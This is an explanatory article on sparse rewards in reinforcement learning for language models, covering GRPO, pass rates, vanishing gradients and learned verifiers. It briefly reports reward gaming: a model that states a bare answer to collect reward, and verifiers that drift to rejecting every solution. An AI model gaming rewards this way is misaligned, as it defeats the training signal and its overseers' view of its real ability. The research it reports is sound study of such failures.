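# Sparse Rewards in Learning from Sequence-Level Feedback, and Ways to Supply a Learning Signal

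## Sequence-level feedback and how often it is zero

Sequence-level feedback is a single score for a language model's complete output, with no scores for its parts. Developers train models on such scores by reinforcement learning. The model writes outputs, a program or another model scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring outputs more probable. This training needs some outputs that succeed and some that fail. On hard tasks, nearly all outputs fail and score zero, and researchers call such a reward sparse.

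*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, as a test case. The task is to count the ordered pairs (x, y) of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y), so every solution lies on one of two lines. The line 4x = 3y contains 51 integer points in the range, and the line 3x = −2y contains 67. The origin lies on both, so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117.

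In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the language model is the *policy*, written π(y | x): a probability distribution over outputs y given a prompt x. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. One complete output sampled from the policy is a *rollout*. A *verifier* is a program or model that decides whether an output is correct. Here a few lines of code suffice, which pick out the final answer and compare it with 117. The resulting *outcome reward* r is 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. A rollout that finds both lines, counts 51 and 67 and forgets that it has counted the origin twice ends at 118. It scores 0, and so does a page of gibberish. (A rollout that stumbles on 117 by a wrong route scores 1, an error that matters more when a reward function has to learn from few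 successes.)

The *pass rate* p is the probability that one rollout on a given prompt earns the reward. It is the total probability that the policy places on correct outputs:

p = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y), summed over all outputs y.

Nobody can compute that sum, so researchers estimate it by sampling; Clay and colleagues drew 128 rollouts on the AIME problem. A related measure, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of k rollouts succeeds. For independent rollouts with pass rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a problem with a pass rate of 2% has a pass@32 of about 48%. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, call a problem hard for a given starting model if its pass@k stays near zero even when k is large, so a problem can be hard for one model and not for another.

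### One training step

The usual algorithm for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced in 2024. For each prompt it samples a group of G rollouts and lets the verifier score them. It then turns each reward into an *advantage*, a number that sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that rollout. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, give the standard form:

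A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

A rollout's advantage is its reward minus a baseline, the group's mean reward, and the difference is then divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight rollouts on the AIME problem produce one correct answer, 117, and seven wrong ones. The mean reward is 0.125, so the correct rollout is 0.875 above the baseline and each wrong one is 0.125 below it. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.33, gives advantages of roughly +2.65 and −0.38. Some variants omit the division. Qu and colleagues omit it, and so does *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), on the ground that this avoids an instability.

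The update then maximises the average, over all rollouts i and all their tokens t, of

min( ρ · A_i , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i )

where ρ is the probability of the token under the policy in training, divided by its probability under the slightly older policy that wrote the rollout. At the start of an update ρ is 1. A positive advantage pushes it up and a negative one pushes it down, and the clip removes the incentive to push much further than ε from 1 in a single update. Many implementations also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Every token in a rollout receives the same A_i. In the correct rollout, the step that factors the equation gets +2.65, and so does any idle remark along the way.

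If all eight rollouts are wrong, every reward is zero and so is the mean, which makes every advantage zero. The eight rollouts used compute but contribute nothing to the part of the update that depends on reward. The same applies to agents, which are models that act over many turns by running a command or opening a web page, reading the result and acting again, with a single reward for the whole sequence of actions. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026), a paper on such agents, calls a set of rollouts on one task that all score zero an *all-fail group*.

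### A short history

Before 2020, researchers studied learning from one score per output mainly in machine translation and in semantic parsing, the conversion of a sentence into a formal query such as SQL. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) describes systems that learned from ratings of translations on a five-point scale. It calls this feedback very sparse relative to the number of possible outputs, because a user rates only the one output on the screen. Those ratings were graded, as were the scores of the reward models (learned functions that predict the score an output deserves) that developers later used to train chat assistants. The reasoning models that followed, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, brought verifiers that return only 0 or 1. *VAPO* (April 2025), from ByteDance's Seed team,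 pointed out that this made the signal sparser and that the models' long chains of reasoning make a non-zero reward rarer still.

### Why successes are rare

With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and an output of 100 tokens, there are 30,000^100 possible outputs, a number with 448 digits. Kreutzer and colleagues give this count for translation and note that in the extreme case, where a query must return one specific answer, only one output may be correct. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) analyzes the worst case for an agent. If exactly one sequence of L actions succeeds, and the agent chooses uniformly at random among a fixed number of actions at each step, it succeeds with probability (number of actions)^−L. With ten actions and seven steps, the agent succeeds in one of every ten million episodes on average.

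The raw count overstates the difficulty because training on text has already concentrated the policy on sensible outputs. Many differently worded derivations for the AIME problem also end in 117, and the chance of success is the total probability the policy places on all of them. The number of steps in a task better explains why success can be rare. If a task takes H steps and the model gets each one right with probability q, it completes the task with probability q^H. At q = 0.9, a task of four steps succeeds 66% of the time, and a task of 50 steps succeeds 0.5% of the time, or about once in 190 rollouts. A task of 100 steps succeeds about once in 38,000. The success rate is also very sensitive to q, and at q = 0.99 the 50-step task succeeds 61% of the time.

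Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the same formula for length. A model can complete about ln(s) / ln(q) steps with success rate s. For a success rate of one half, this gives 7 steps at q = 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. They explicitly assume that each step succeeds independently and with the same probability, and that the model never repairs a mistake, though none of these assumptions quite holds.

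Models do repair mistakes, especially when they reason at length before answering, and this raises the pass rate above q^H. The pass rate can also fall below q^H, for example when per-step accuracy declines during the task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running sum, one word per turn, without intermediate reasoning. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% on the whole task within 15 turns, whereas a model with a constant 99% accuracy per step would not have done so until turn 69. Planting errors in the record of earlier turns lowered accuracy on later turns further, but not for models that reasoned before each answer.

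Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran four preregistered experiments with two open reasoning models and found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the opening steps that the short and long versions shared. So q for a given step falls when the step is part of a longer task. The longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect.

Averaged over many tasks, however, success rates on long tasks are higher than a constant failure rate would predict. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, had proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a human would need, so that doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. In 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis because of this mismatch and concluded that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao proves that the data cannot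 establish such a decline, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, produces the same curve. In such a mixture, successes on very long tasks come mostly from the easy ones.

In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026), success fell more slowly with length than the formula predicts. The untrained Qwen3-1.7B solved 13.4% of synthetic maths problems at a length of 8, and 5.6% at both 16 and 24. A constant q fitted to the shortest problems would predict 1.8% at 16 and 0.2% at 24. Guessable answers could explain why the rate stopped falling, though this is a conjecture.

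The formula therefore helps explain why long tasks fail so much more often than short ones, but it is not a reliable forecast for any given length. Where its assumptions hold, success quickly becomes very rare as tasks get longer. In a simulated task that Fu and colleagues built to illustrate this, a single success took more than 12 million samples.

### How often the score is zero in practice

Published measurements variously count prompts that no rollout solves, groups that yield no advantage, or single rollouts that score zero. Several come from ordinary maths and programming sets. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) counts zero-reward prompts before and after one pass of GRPO over the data. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small Llama model on 200 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. For agents, *Practical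 Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports on a 14-billion-parameter model that tried to fix about 280 real bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from GitHub repositories, and *MAG* (2026) covers an agent that operates websites.

| Source | Model and task | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, DAPO-Math-17K | Problems with no success in 32 rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens | More than half |
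| Agrawal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Instruct 1.5B and 7B, MATH | Prompts with zero reward | 45.6% and 41.7%; after one pass 39.9% and 39.3% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | The same models, DAPO-Math | Prompts with zero reward | 82.9% and 79.2%; after one pass 78.2% and 77.5% |
| Feng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH and Numina 1.5 | All-fail groups of 16 | Nearly 45% early in training, about 35% at the end |
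| Singh and colleagues | LLaMA-3.2-1B, MBPP | Groups of 4 with zero advantage; rollouts with zero reward | 74%; 83% |
| *MAG* | Web agent, 174 tasks | Tasks with no success in 6 rollouts | 149; at the tenth round of GRPO 137 |
| Verma | 14B model, SWE-bench | Rollouts that passed any test, at step 146 | About 5% |

The 74% on MBPP slightly overstates how often every rollout in a group fails, because a group in which every rollout succeeds also has zero advantage. All-fail groups must still make up most of the 74%, since 83% of rollouts received zero reward. Singh and colleagues also report that the reward stayed at zero for about the first 600 training steps. Verma's 5% overstates the model's ability to fix bugs, since passing any test is easier than fixing the bug. To fix a bug, the model must make a long run of correct edits before the tests pass, and at each turn it can choose any possible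 shell command.

The choice of problems affects the share of zero-reward prompts far more than the other variables in the table. Going from MATH to the harder DAPO-Math nearly doubles the share for both of Agrawal and colleagues' models. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters lowers it by only about four percentage points, and one pass of training lowers it by two to six. All the models whose size the table gives are small, between 1 and 14 billion parameters. A stronger model would do better on the same problems but would have the same difficulty on a harder set.

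The failures are also concentrated in particular tasks. Before GRPO, the web agent succeeded in 4.9% of its sampled rollouts. If every task had shared that pass rate, the agent would have solved about 26% of the tasks at least once in six tries, but it solved only 14.4%. It solved a few tasks repeatedly and most not at all, so many tasks had a pass rate at or near zero even though the average was about 5%. *Max Out GRPO Signal* calls these tasks the dead zone. Plain GRPO left about 65% of the problems in that paper's hard set unsolved in 16 tries.

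The pass rate below which training fails depends on how many rollouts the developer can run. Clay and colleagues give a rough indication from a toy task in which the model had to produce a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B started with a probability of about 3.5% and learned the quotation after about 40 steps without progress, while Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The models also differ in size and generation, so the comparison does not establish a threshold.

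### Zeros that do not reflect inability

Some of the zeros in such counts have little to do with what the model can solve. In *Hints, Critics, and Teachers*, Qiqian Fu (2026) sampled eight rollouts from Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that reads images as well as text, on each of 52,964 visual maths problems. The training reward required the answer to appear in the form "Answer: X". Only 3.5% of the outputs were correct under that rule, but 43.4% were correct when scored by meaning.

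Fu then used the scoring by meaning to collect problems that were hard for the model, those it solved at most once in eight tries. On the 20,830 used in training, it answered 3.6% of rollouts correctly, and at the start all four rollouts failed in 85% to 97% of groups. This rate would look the same on a training dashboard as the earlier 3.5%, but here the model could not do the problems, whereas before it had mostly written its answers in the wrong form.

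A zero caused by formatting gives the update no more signal than any other zero. But a developer can easily remove it with a more tolerant answer extractor or a few examples of the expected form, without the more elaborate remedies for sparse reward. The greater danger is in selecting problems, because a developer who used the strict checker to pick "hard" ones would end up with a set of formatting failures.

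Length limits can also make easy problems look hard, as Qu and colleagues warn, because a rollout that hits the token limit before it states an answer scores zero, however sound its reasoning. They therefore let rollouts run to completion, up to 32,000 tokens, before they label a problem. They have found that training on problems that only seem hard for this reason is seldom difficult, because the model learns to compress its reasoning. Their count for DAPO-Math-17K used a limit of 16,000 tokens, so it may include some problems on which the model only ran out of tokens. The limit affects pass rates even on a set chosen for difficulty, where Fu, Frans and colleagues measured a pass rate of zero for Qwen3-4B-Instruct at 4,000 tokens and 0.4% at 8,000.

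That set also shows that a short run of failures proves little. Fu, Frans and colleagues had kept only problems that the model failed 16 times out of 16 at the 8,000-token limit, yet the pass rate at that limit was still slightly above zero. A problem with a pass rate of 5% has about a one in five chance of remaining unsolved after 32 tries. A label such as "unsolvable" should therefore come with the number of tries. Qu and colleagues go up to k = 128.

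Real inability seems to explain at least part of the model's failure on Verma's repository bugs. Over six versions of the run, Verma fixed a collapse in which the model's outputs had shrunk to about four tokens, and added partial credit for activity such as running commands and producing edits. The last version was stable for 146 steps but solved essentially no more bugs than at the start. Verma attributes this to the model being too small for the task under that reward and with so few bugs to learn from, but notes that models of the same size do well on coding tasks with denser rewards.

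## Why samples that all score zero teach the model nothing

In GRPO, a group of samples that all fail adds nothing to the update because every reward equals the group's mean, which makes every advantage zero. A different advantage formula can avoid this, but the gradient of the pass rate is still proportional to the pass rate. On a problem the model almost never solves, even an exact update would be tiny, and an update estimated from a few rollouts is mostly noise.

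### The gradient of the pass rate

Training moves the model's parameters along a gradient, written ∇, which points in the direction in which some quantity rises fastest and whose length gives the rate of the rise. Here the quantity is p, the sum of π(y | x) · r(x, y) over all outputs y. Only π depends on the parameters, and ∇π = π · ∇log π, so

∇p = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x).

Wrong outputs have r = 0 and drop out of the sum. The probabilities of the correct outputs add up to p, so dividing them by p gives the policy's distribution over its own successes. Therefore

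∇p = p · μ,

where μ is the average of ∇log π(y | x) over successful rollouts, the direction that makes typical successes more probable. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the equivalent statement that μ is the gradient of log p. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) writes the same gradient as p(1 − p) times the difference between the average over successes and the average over failures, which makes clear that it vanishes at both ends of the scale.

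Suppose a batch contains one problem with a pass rate of 0.5 and another with a pass rate of 0.001, and μ has the same length for both. The easier problem then contributes 500 times as much to the update. For a task of H steps with accuracy q at each step, the pass rate is p = q^H, so under the same assumption the gradient shrinks exponentially as H grows.

Dividing by p would make hard and easy problems count equally. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* does roughly this with its MaxRL method, which averages the gradients over the K successful rollouts instead of over all N. When K is zero, there is nothing to average, so the method skips the prompt. *SERA* (2026) shows that the expected update of the practical version is therefore μ multiplied by 1 − (1 − p)^(N−1). With 64 rollouts and a pass rate of 0.001, that factor is about 6%. The reweighting helps on problems that the model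 sometimes solves, but when successes are much rarer, the expected update is again proportional to p.

### Signal and noise

A small gradient would be harmless if developers could measure it precisely, since they could scale it up. They estimate it from N rollouts, though, and each failed rollout contributes zero to the plain estimate. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, splits the variance of such estimates into a part from the random number of successes and a part from the differences among the successes. For the plain policy gradient the two parts add up to

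(p / N) · [(1 − p) · ‖μ‖² + S],

where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ and S measures how widely the gradients of individual successes scatter around it. The signal has length p · ‖μ‖. Dividing it by the square root of the variance gives a signal-to-noise ratio of

√(N · p) · ‖μ‖ / √((1 − p) · ‖μ‖² + S).

When p is small, the last fraction hardly depends directly on p, so the ratio per rollout scales as √p. Keeping the ratio constant therefore takes a number of rollouts proportional to 1/p. For example, an average of four successes takes eight rollouts at a pass rate of 0.5 and 4,000 at a pass rate of 0.001.

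In *SPEED-RL*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) reach the same scaling for an estimator whose baseline is the mean reward of the other rollouts. For pass rates below a quarter or above three quarters, they bound the square of the ratio by 4N · p(1 − p). Since September 2025, their preprint has carried a notice that they are investigating an unspecified issue. The scaling also follows from Zheng's formula, so it does not depend on their proof. More sampling on very hard prompts does help, though each success takes about 1/p rollouts. Their conclusion that it is meaningless is too strong, because their own bound grows with N.

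### A flat landscape even without noise

The link between gradients and the spread of rewards predates the current wave of training with verifiers. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for any reward between −1 and 1,

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · σ^(2/3).

V is the expected reward on one prompt, L is the output length in tokens, γ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward across outputs. For a 0/1 reward, V is the pass rate p and σ = √(p(1 − p)), so the bound falls as p^(1/3) when p is small. The identity ∇p = p · μ gives a tighter bound, proportional to p, because the norm of μ is at most about 1.4 · L · γ. The theorem is useful because it also covers other rewards, such as a reward model that gives nearly the same middling score to all of the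 policy's likely outputs, where training stalls even though no score is zero.

The same paper extended the result to PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO takes its clipped update, and tested it with GPT-2 and T5-base on seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many prompts had a low average reward and almost no spread in reward, and reinforcement learning barely improved them. A higher learning rate, a different sampling temperature and a bonus for varied output did not solve the problem. The Adam optimizer did not solve it either, because it rescales the gradient summed over the batch, so a prompt with a vanishing gradient remains negligible compared with the others.

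*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the gradient vanishes at the start of training, the higher derivatives vanish too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly. Raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least of order (variance of the reward)^(−1/3). When rewards are 0 or 1 and the pass rate is already low, reducing it a thousandfold makes this minimum time ten times longer, and the true time may be far longer still. The proof assumes exact gradients, as if the developer had unlimited rollouts, so training would be slow even without sampling noise. The bound uses the average variance over the training prompts, so a set with plenty of moderately hard problems is not subject to the same delay.

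### How often a group is mixed

GRPO gets a signal from a prompt only if its group contains both a success and a failure. All G rollouts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly give the chance of a mixed group as

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G,

which is close to G · p when p is small.

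| Pass rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.16% | 0.6% |

At a pass rate of 0.001, it takes an average of about 125 groups of eight, or roughly 1,000 rollouts, to get one with both successes and failures. With groups of 64, it takes about 16 groups, which is again roughly 1,000 rollouts. Larger groups therefore produce the first success in fewer training steps, but they don't reduce the number of rollouts needed.

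GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives a rare success more weight. A lone success among G rollouts has an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for eight rollouts and 7.9 for 64. For small p, this makes the expected update about √(G − 1) times the plain gradient p · μ. The multiplier doesn't depend on p, so the update still shrinks in proportion to p. The extra weight also makes one rollout largely determine what the model learns from the problem, whether or not its reasoning was sound.

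### Baselines from outside the group

Some algorithms use a baseline other than the group's mean, such as a running average of past rewards or the output of a value function, which is a second model trained to predict the expected reward. If this baseline b is above zero, each rollout in an all-fail group gets an advantage of −b, so the update no longer vanishes. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayesian estimate of the pass rate that is never zero. After eight failures in eight tries, it equals (0 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.1. *BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) clusters prompts by meaning and mixes each cluster's past average reward into the baseline.

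Probabilities sum to one, so the gradients of log π average to zero over all outputs. If successes have probability p and average gradient μ, the average gradient over failures must be −p/(1 − p) · μ. Lowering the probability of eight failures with a baseline of b = 0.1 therefore moves the parameters, on average, by 0.1 · p/(1 − p) · μ. This is the correct direction, but at p = 0.001 the length is a ten-thousandth of μ, while the random part of the same update is a few hundredths of a typical rollout's gradient. The model becomes less likely to repeat these eight failures but gets almost no indication of what to write instead, and nearly all the alternatives are also wrong.

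More generally, a baseline that does not depend on the rollout it is applied to leaves the expected gradient at p · μ and changes only the noise. An accurate value function would also predict a reward close to zero on a hopeless prompt, so the advantages would again be close to zero. A value function can help when it scores partial outputs, because it may have learned from other problems which openings tend to lead to success. But it has to learn this from the same scarce rewards, and Chang and colleagues cite that difficulty and the need for a second large model as reasons not to use one. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their method averaged 51.7% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 45.5% for their own GRPO run. The method also changes the advantages in mixed groups, so the gain is not evidence that all-fail groups have become informative.

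### Unseen and negligible success

If a model fails a problem in all n tries, its pass rate on that problem could still be as high as 31% for n = 8, 4.6% for n = 64 and 0.6% for n = 512, at the 95% confidence level. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the starting model failed 823 of 5,584 MATH training problems in all eight tries. Many of these may well have pass rates of several percent.

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, used a stricter test. They sampled 64 solutions from Qwen3-1.7B for each of 2,000 competition problems, and all 64 failed on 147 of them. In new samples on those 147 problems, pass@8 averaged 2.2%, which corresponds to an average pass rate of about 0.3%, or one success in roughly 360 rollouts. Pass rates probably vary widely across these problems, with some near 1% or 2% and others so low that the model would not succeed in a million tries.

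If the model can succeed at a task but hasn't yet done so in the samples, a developer can sample more rollouts and will eventually get a group with both successes and failures. If the pass rate is negligible, extra rollouts are wasted, and the developer has to change the task, the reward, the point from which the model starts, or the model itself. The boundary between the two cases depends on the budget. Sampling a few hundred rollouts to get one success is practical for a short maths problem, but may not be for an agent that takes an hour per attempt.

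Sampling settings also affect whether all of a problem's samples score zero. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), raising the output limit of gpt-oss-120b from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6%. Verma reports an extreme case on Countdown, a simple arithmetic puzzle, where a limit of 256 tokens cut off every rollout, but with a limit of 1,024 the reward rose to 2.96 out of about 3.

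### What ordinary training does to unsolved problems

Zhu and Han tracked their 147 problems through 1,200 steps of GRPO on the full set of 2,000. Average pass@8 on the 147 rose to about 24% by step 300 to 400 and stayed there. At the end, more than 75% of the problems still showed no success. Fresh samples at the start had already given 2.2%, so the rise to 24% is a real improvement and not just a correction of unlucky labels. However, the final count is less strict than the label used to select the problems, because it uses only eight rollouts per problem. A problem with a 2% pass rate would show no success in eight rollouts 85% of the time. The result also comes from one run of one small model.

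The problems' own rollouts can explain little of the early rise. If the run's batch size of 128 refers to prompts, training visited each problem about 77 times. At a 2.2% chance per visit, a problem would have produced fewer than two mixed groups during the run, unless its pass rate had already risen for some other reason. Zhu and Han attribute the improvement mainly to the model's general progress on the other problems. *Don't Let Gains FADE* reports similarly strong transfer in software engineering, where the pass rate on SWE-bench Verified tasks that the model never saw in training rose from 0.44 to 0.77, matching the gain on the tasks it trained on. A problem that produces no gradient can therefore become solvable if the training set contains related problems that do produce one.

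*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a training run on 190 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had either solved in all 512 rollouts or failed in all 512. The advantages vanished, so the update contained only the penalty for moving away from the reference model. That penalty pulls the policy back to where it started, so it cannot teach the model anything new. Because the set included both kinds of problem, the run confirms that groups with uniform rewards provide no learning signal, but it does not isolate the effect of the unsolved problems.

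The same paper reports results for three models, each trained only on problems it had failed in all eight tries. For the Qwen models, at least, this training was almost useless. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks went from 30.9% to 31.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 36.1% to 35.5% for the 7B version. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct fell from 21.3% to 19.7%. Training on problems solved in some but not all of eight tries raised the two Qwen models' averages to 38.1% and 47.6%, while the DeepSeek model stayed at 21.3%.

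Zhang, Han and colleagues looked for the same effect across the checkpoints of two GRPO variants and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-fail problems and the test score relative to the other variant. This is weak evidence that all-fail groups cause poor performance, since a better model fails fewer problems and also scores higher on tests. Their 1.5B and 7B runs did clearly waste samples, because more than 35% of the prompts gave zero advantage. At that rate, a developer must sample about one and a half times as many prompts to fill a batch with useful ones.

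### The sudden change from unsolved to solved

When an unsolved problem does become solvable, its reward often stays near zero for a long time and then rises steeply. The gradient formula predicts this shape. A step along ∇p changes p by an amount proportional to the square of the gradient's length, so

dp/dt = p² · ‖μ‖².

If ‖μ‖ stays roughly constant while p is small, doubling the pass rate from 0.1% to 0.2% takes fifty times as long as doubling it from 5% to 10%. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the curve looks flat for almost all of the training time. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar pattern for a model trained on a mixture of shorter and longer tasks. The model masters one length, gets almost no reward on the next for a long period, and then masters that one quickly. During the flat period, most of the reward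 comes from lucky guesses, whose gradients point in no useful direction.

Some of the apparent jumps come from how researchers count. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a fixed set of 1,024 problems and called a problem solved if at least one of 64 rollouts was correct. In one continuation of the run, an average of 120 problems went from unsolved to solved, but 116 went the other way. In another, the numbers were about 118 and 103. A problem with a 1% pass rate often changes label by chance, and a yes-or-no label jumps even when the pass rate rises smoothly. They also find that failures on problems about to be solved differ from other failures in how uncertain the model was near the start of the output, though any forecast based on this difference is noisy because so many problems change label in both directions.

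Runs on a single problem give a clearer view, because the reward is averaged over many rollouts of the same problem. The study of sample difficulty trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of ten problems that it had failed in all eight attempts. The reward stayed at 0.00 on three problems and rose from 0.00 to 0.98 or 0.99 on four. On the other three, it started between 0.02 and 0.43 and ended at 0.99 or above. These runs filled each batch with copies of one problem. At the paper's usual settings, that means 1,024 rollouts of the problem per step, compared with eight in an ordinary run, so these runs could find successes that ordinary training would almost always miss.

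Seven runs reached a high reward on the training problem. Four of them raised accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark above the base model's 64%, but three lowered it, in the worst case to 48%, so a high reward did not mean that the model had learned to reason better. In one of those three runs, the model earned its reward on a geometry problem by stating the answer, 40, with no derivation. Training reinforced this behavior until the average output shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and accuracy on other problems fell as well.

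## Learning a reward function when successes are rare

For many tasks, no program can decide whether an answer is right. Developers then train a reward model to predict the score, and the policy learns from those predictions. Like the policy, the reward model needs examples of success, and on hard tasks both depend on the same few rollouts that happen to succeed. Any mistakes in the reward model's predictions then become part of the policy's training signal.

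*Sequence Prediction with Unlabeled Data by Reward Function Learning* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) was an early use of a learned reward to make up for scarce labels. It fitted a reward function to labelled data and used the function's predictions as a pseudo reward on unlabelled data. Existing methods computed the reward by comparing each output with a reference sequence, so they could train only on data that had references. A developer might apply the same idea to hard tasks by fitting the reward function on problems the model sometimes solves and using it on problems the model almost never solves. This works only if the reward function stays accurate on problems unlike those it learned from.

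### Fitting a reward to scored outputs

The simplest learned reward is a classifier R(x, y) that estimates the probability that output y is a correct answer to prompt x. Training minimises the cross-entropy over outputs with known scores r:

loss = −r · log R(x, y) − (1 − r) · log(1 − R(x, y)).

Suppose the pass rate is 1%, so 10,000 scored rollouts contain about 100 successes. A classifier that starts by returning 0.5 for every output has an average loss of 0.693. If it learns only that successes are rare, and returns 0.01 every time, its loss falls by 92% to 0.056. It is also 99% accurate if a score of 0.01 counts as predicting failure, but it still can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

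Many reward models learn from pairs of outputs instead. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, give the usual loss for a preferred output y₁ and a rejected output y₂:

loss = −log σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)),

where R can now be any number and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. A constant score gains nothing here, because it cancels in the difference. But both outputs answer the same prompt, so if correctness decides which one is preferred, an all-fail group supplies no pairs. A group of eight with one success supplies seven pairs, all containing that same success.

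A generative verifier is a language model that writes out a check of a solution and ends with a verdict. Developers can also train it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the verdict matches the known score. Here again, the model can learn to give the same verdict for every solution, which is easy to observe.

### Verifiers that reject everything

In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a solver with GRPO and saved the solutions it wrote during training. They then had a small model write critiques of these solutions, with access to the reference solution. They fine-tuned a verifier on the critiques that reached the right verdict, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. When about 75% of the solutions used in reinforcement learning were wrong, the verifier quickly drifted towards answering "False" to everything.

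The drift makes sense because answering "False" every time earns an average reward of 0.75, so a verifier whose checks are right 70% of the time earns more by skipping them. Yang and colleagues then sampled right and wrong solutions in equal numbers, which lowered the average reward for always answering "False" to 0.5, and the collapse no longer occurred. They used the finished verifier to weight a vote among 16 solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter solver. Accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 58.2%, against 55.7% for a plain majority vote and 55.5% with the verifier from before reinforcement learning. With a 7-billion-parameter solver, the gain over a majority vote was only 1.2 points.

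A data set with 75% failures has a pass rate of 25%, which is high for hard tasks. At a pass rate of 1%, always predicting failure would score 0.99.

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SCI-Verifier*, also balanced their data to keep the verifier from relying on how common each label is. Their verifier compares answers in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general science with a reference. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.3% on their benchmark, slightly above GPT-5 at 84.9%. The benchmark is balanced too, so a verifier that always gave the same verdict would score 50%. Training also included other steps, such as fine-tuning on filtered reasoning, so we can't tell from the score how much the balancing contributed.

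Balancing in advance is harder when the verifier and the policy train together, since the share of correct solutions keeps changing. *RL Tango* (2025) alternates three updates of a generator with one update of a verifier, which judges the generator's individual steps as well as the final answer. Early in training most solutions were wrong, and under the ordinary GRPO advantage the verifier soon rejected everything. The remedy multiplies the verifier's advantage by a factor that depends on whether the solution under review was correct:

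A = s · (r − mean) / std, with s₊ ∝ 1/√n₊ for correct solutions and s₋ ∝ 1/√n₋ for incorrect ones.

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and a moving average keeps the factors from jumping between batches. If 90% of solutions are wrong, each correct one gets three times the weight of a wrong one, so the wrong solutions together outweigh the correct ones by three to one instead of nine to one. At 99% wrong, the remaining imbalance is about ten to one. The square root only reduces the imbalance, which may be deliberate, since full balancing would let a few correct solutions dominate the update.

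With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the generator, the full method raised the average on five mathematics benchmarks from 37.0% under plain GRPO to 46.1%. The step-level rewards probably account for much of this gain, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reweighting. *RL Tango* also shows, in a smaller experiment, that adding a poor learned reward can be worse than using the outcome reward alone. On a task of joining the last letters of a list of words, a generator trained with a frozen, inaccurate verifier made no progress for the first 20 steps and finished below one trained only on the outcome reward.

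Balancing and reweighting do not create new examples of success. With 10,000 rollouts and a pass rate of 1%, balancing keeps the 100 successes and 100 failures and discards the other 9,800 failures. Reweighting keeps all the failures, but there are still only 100 successes to learn from.

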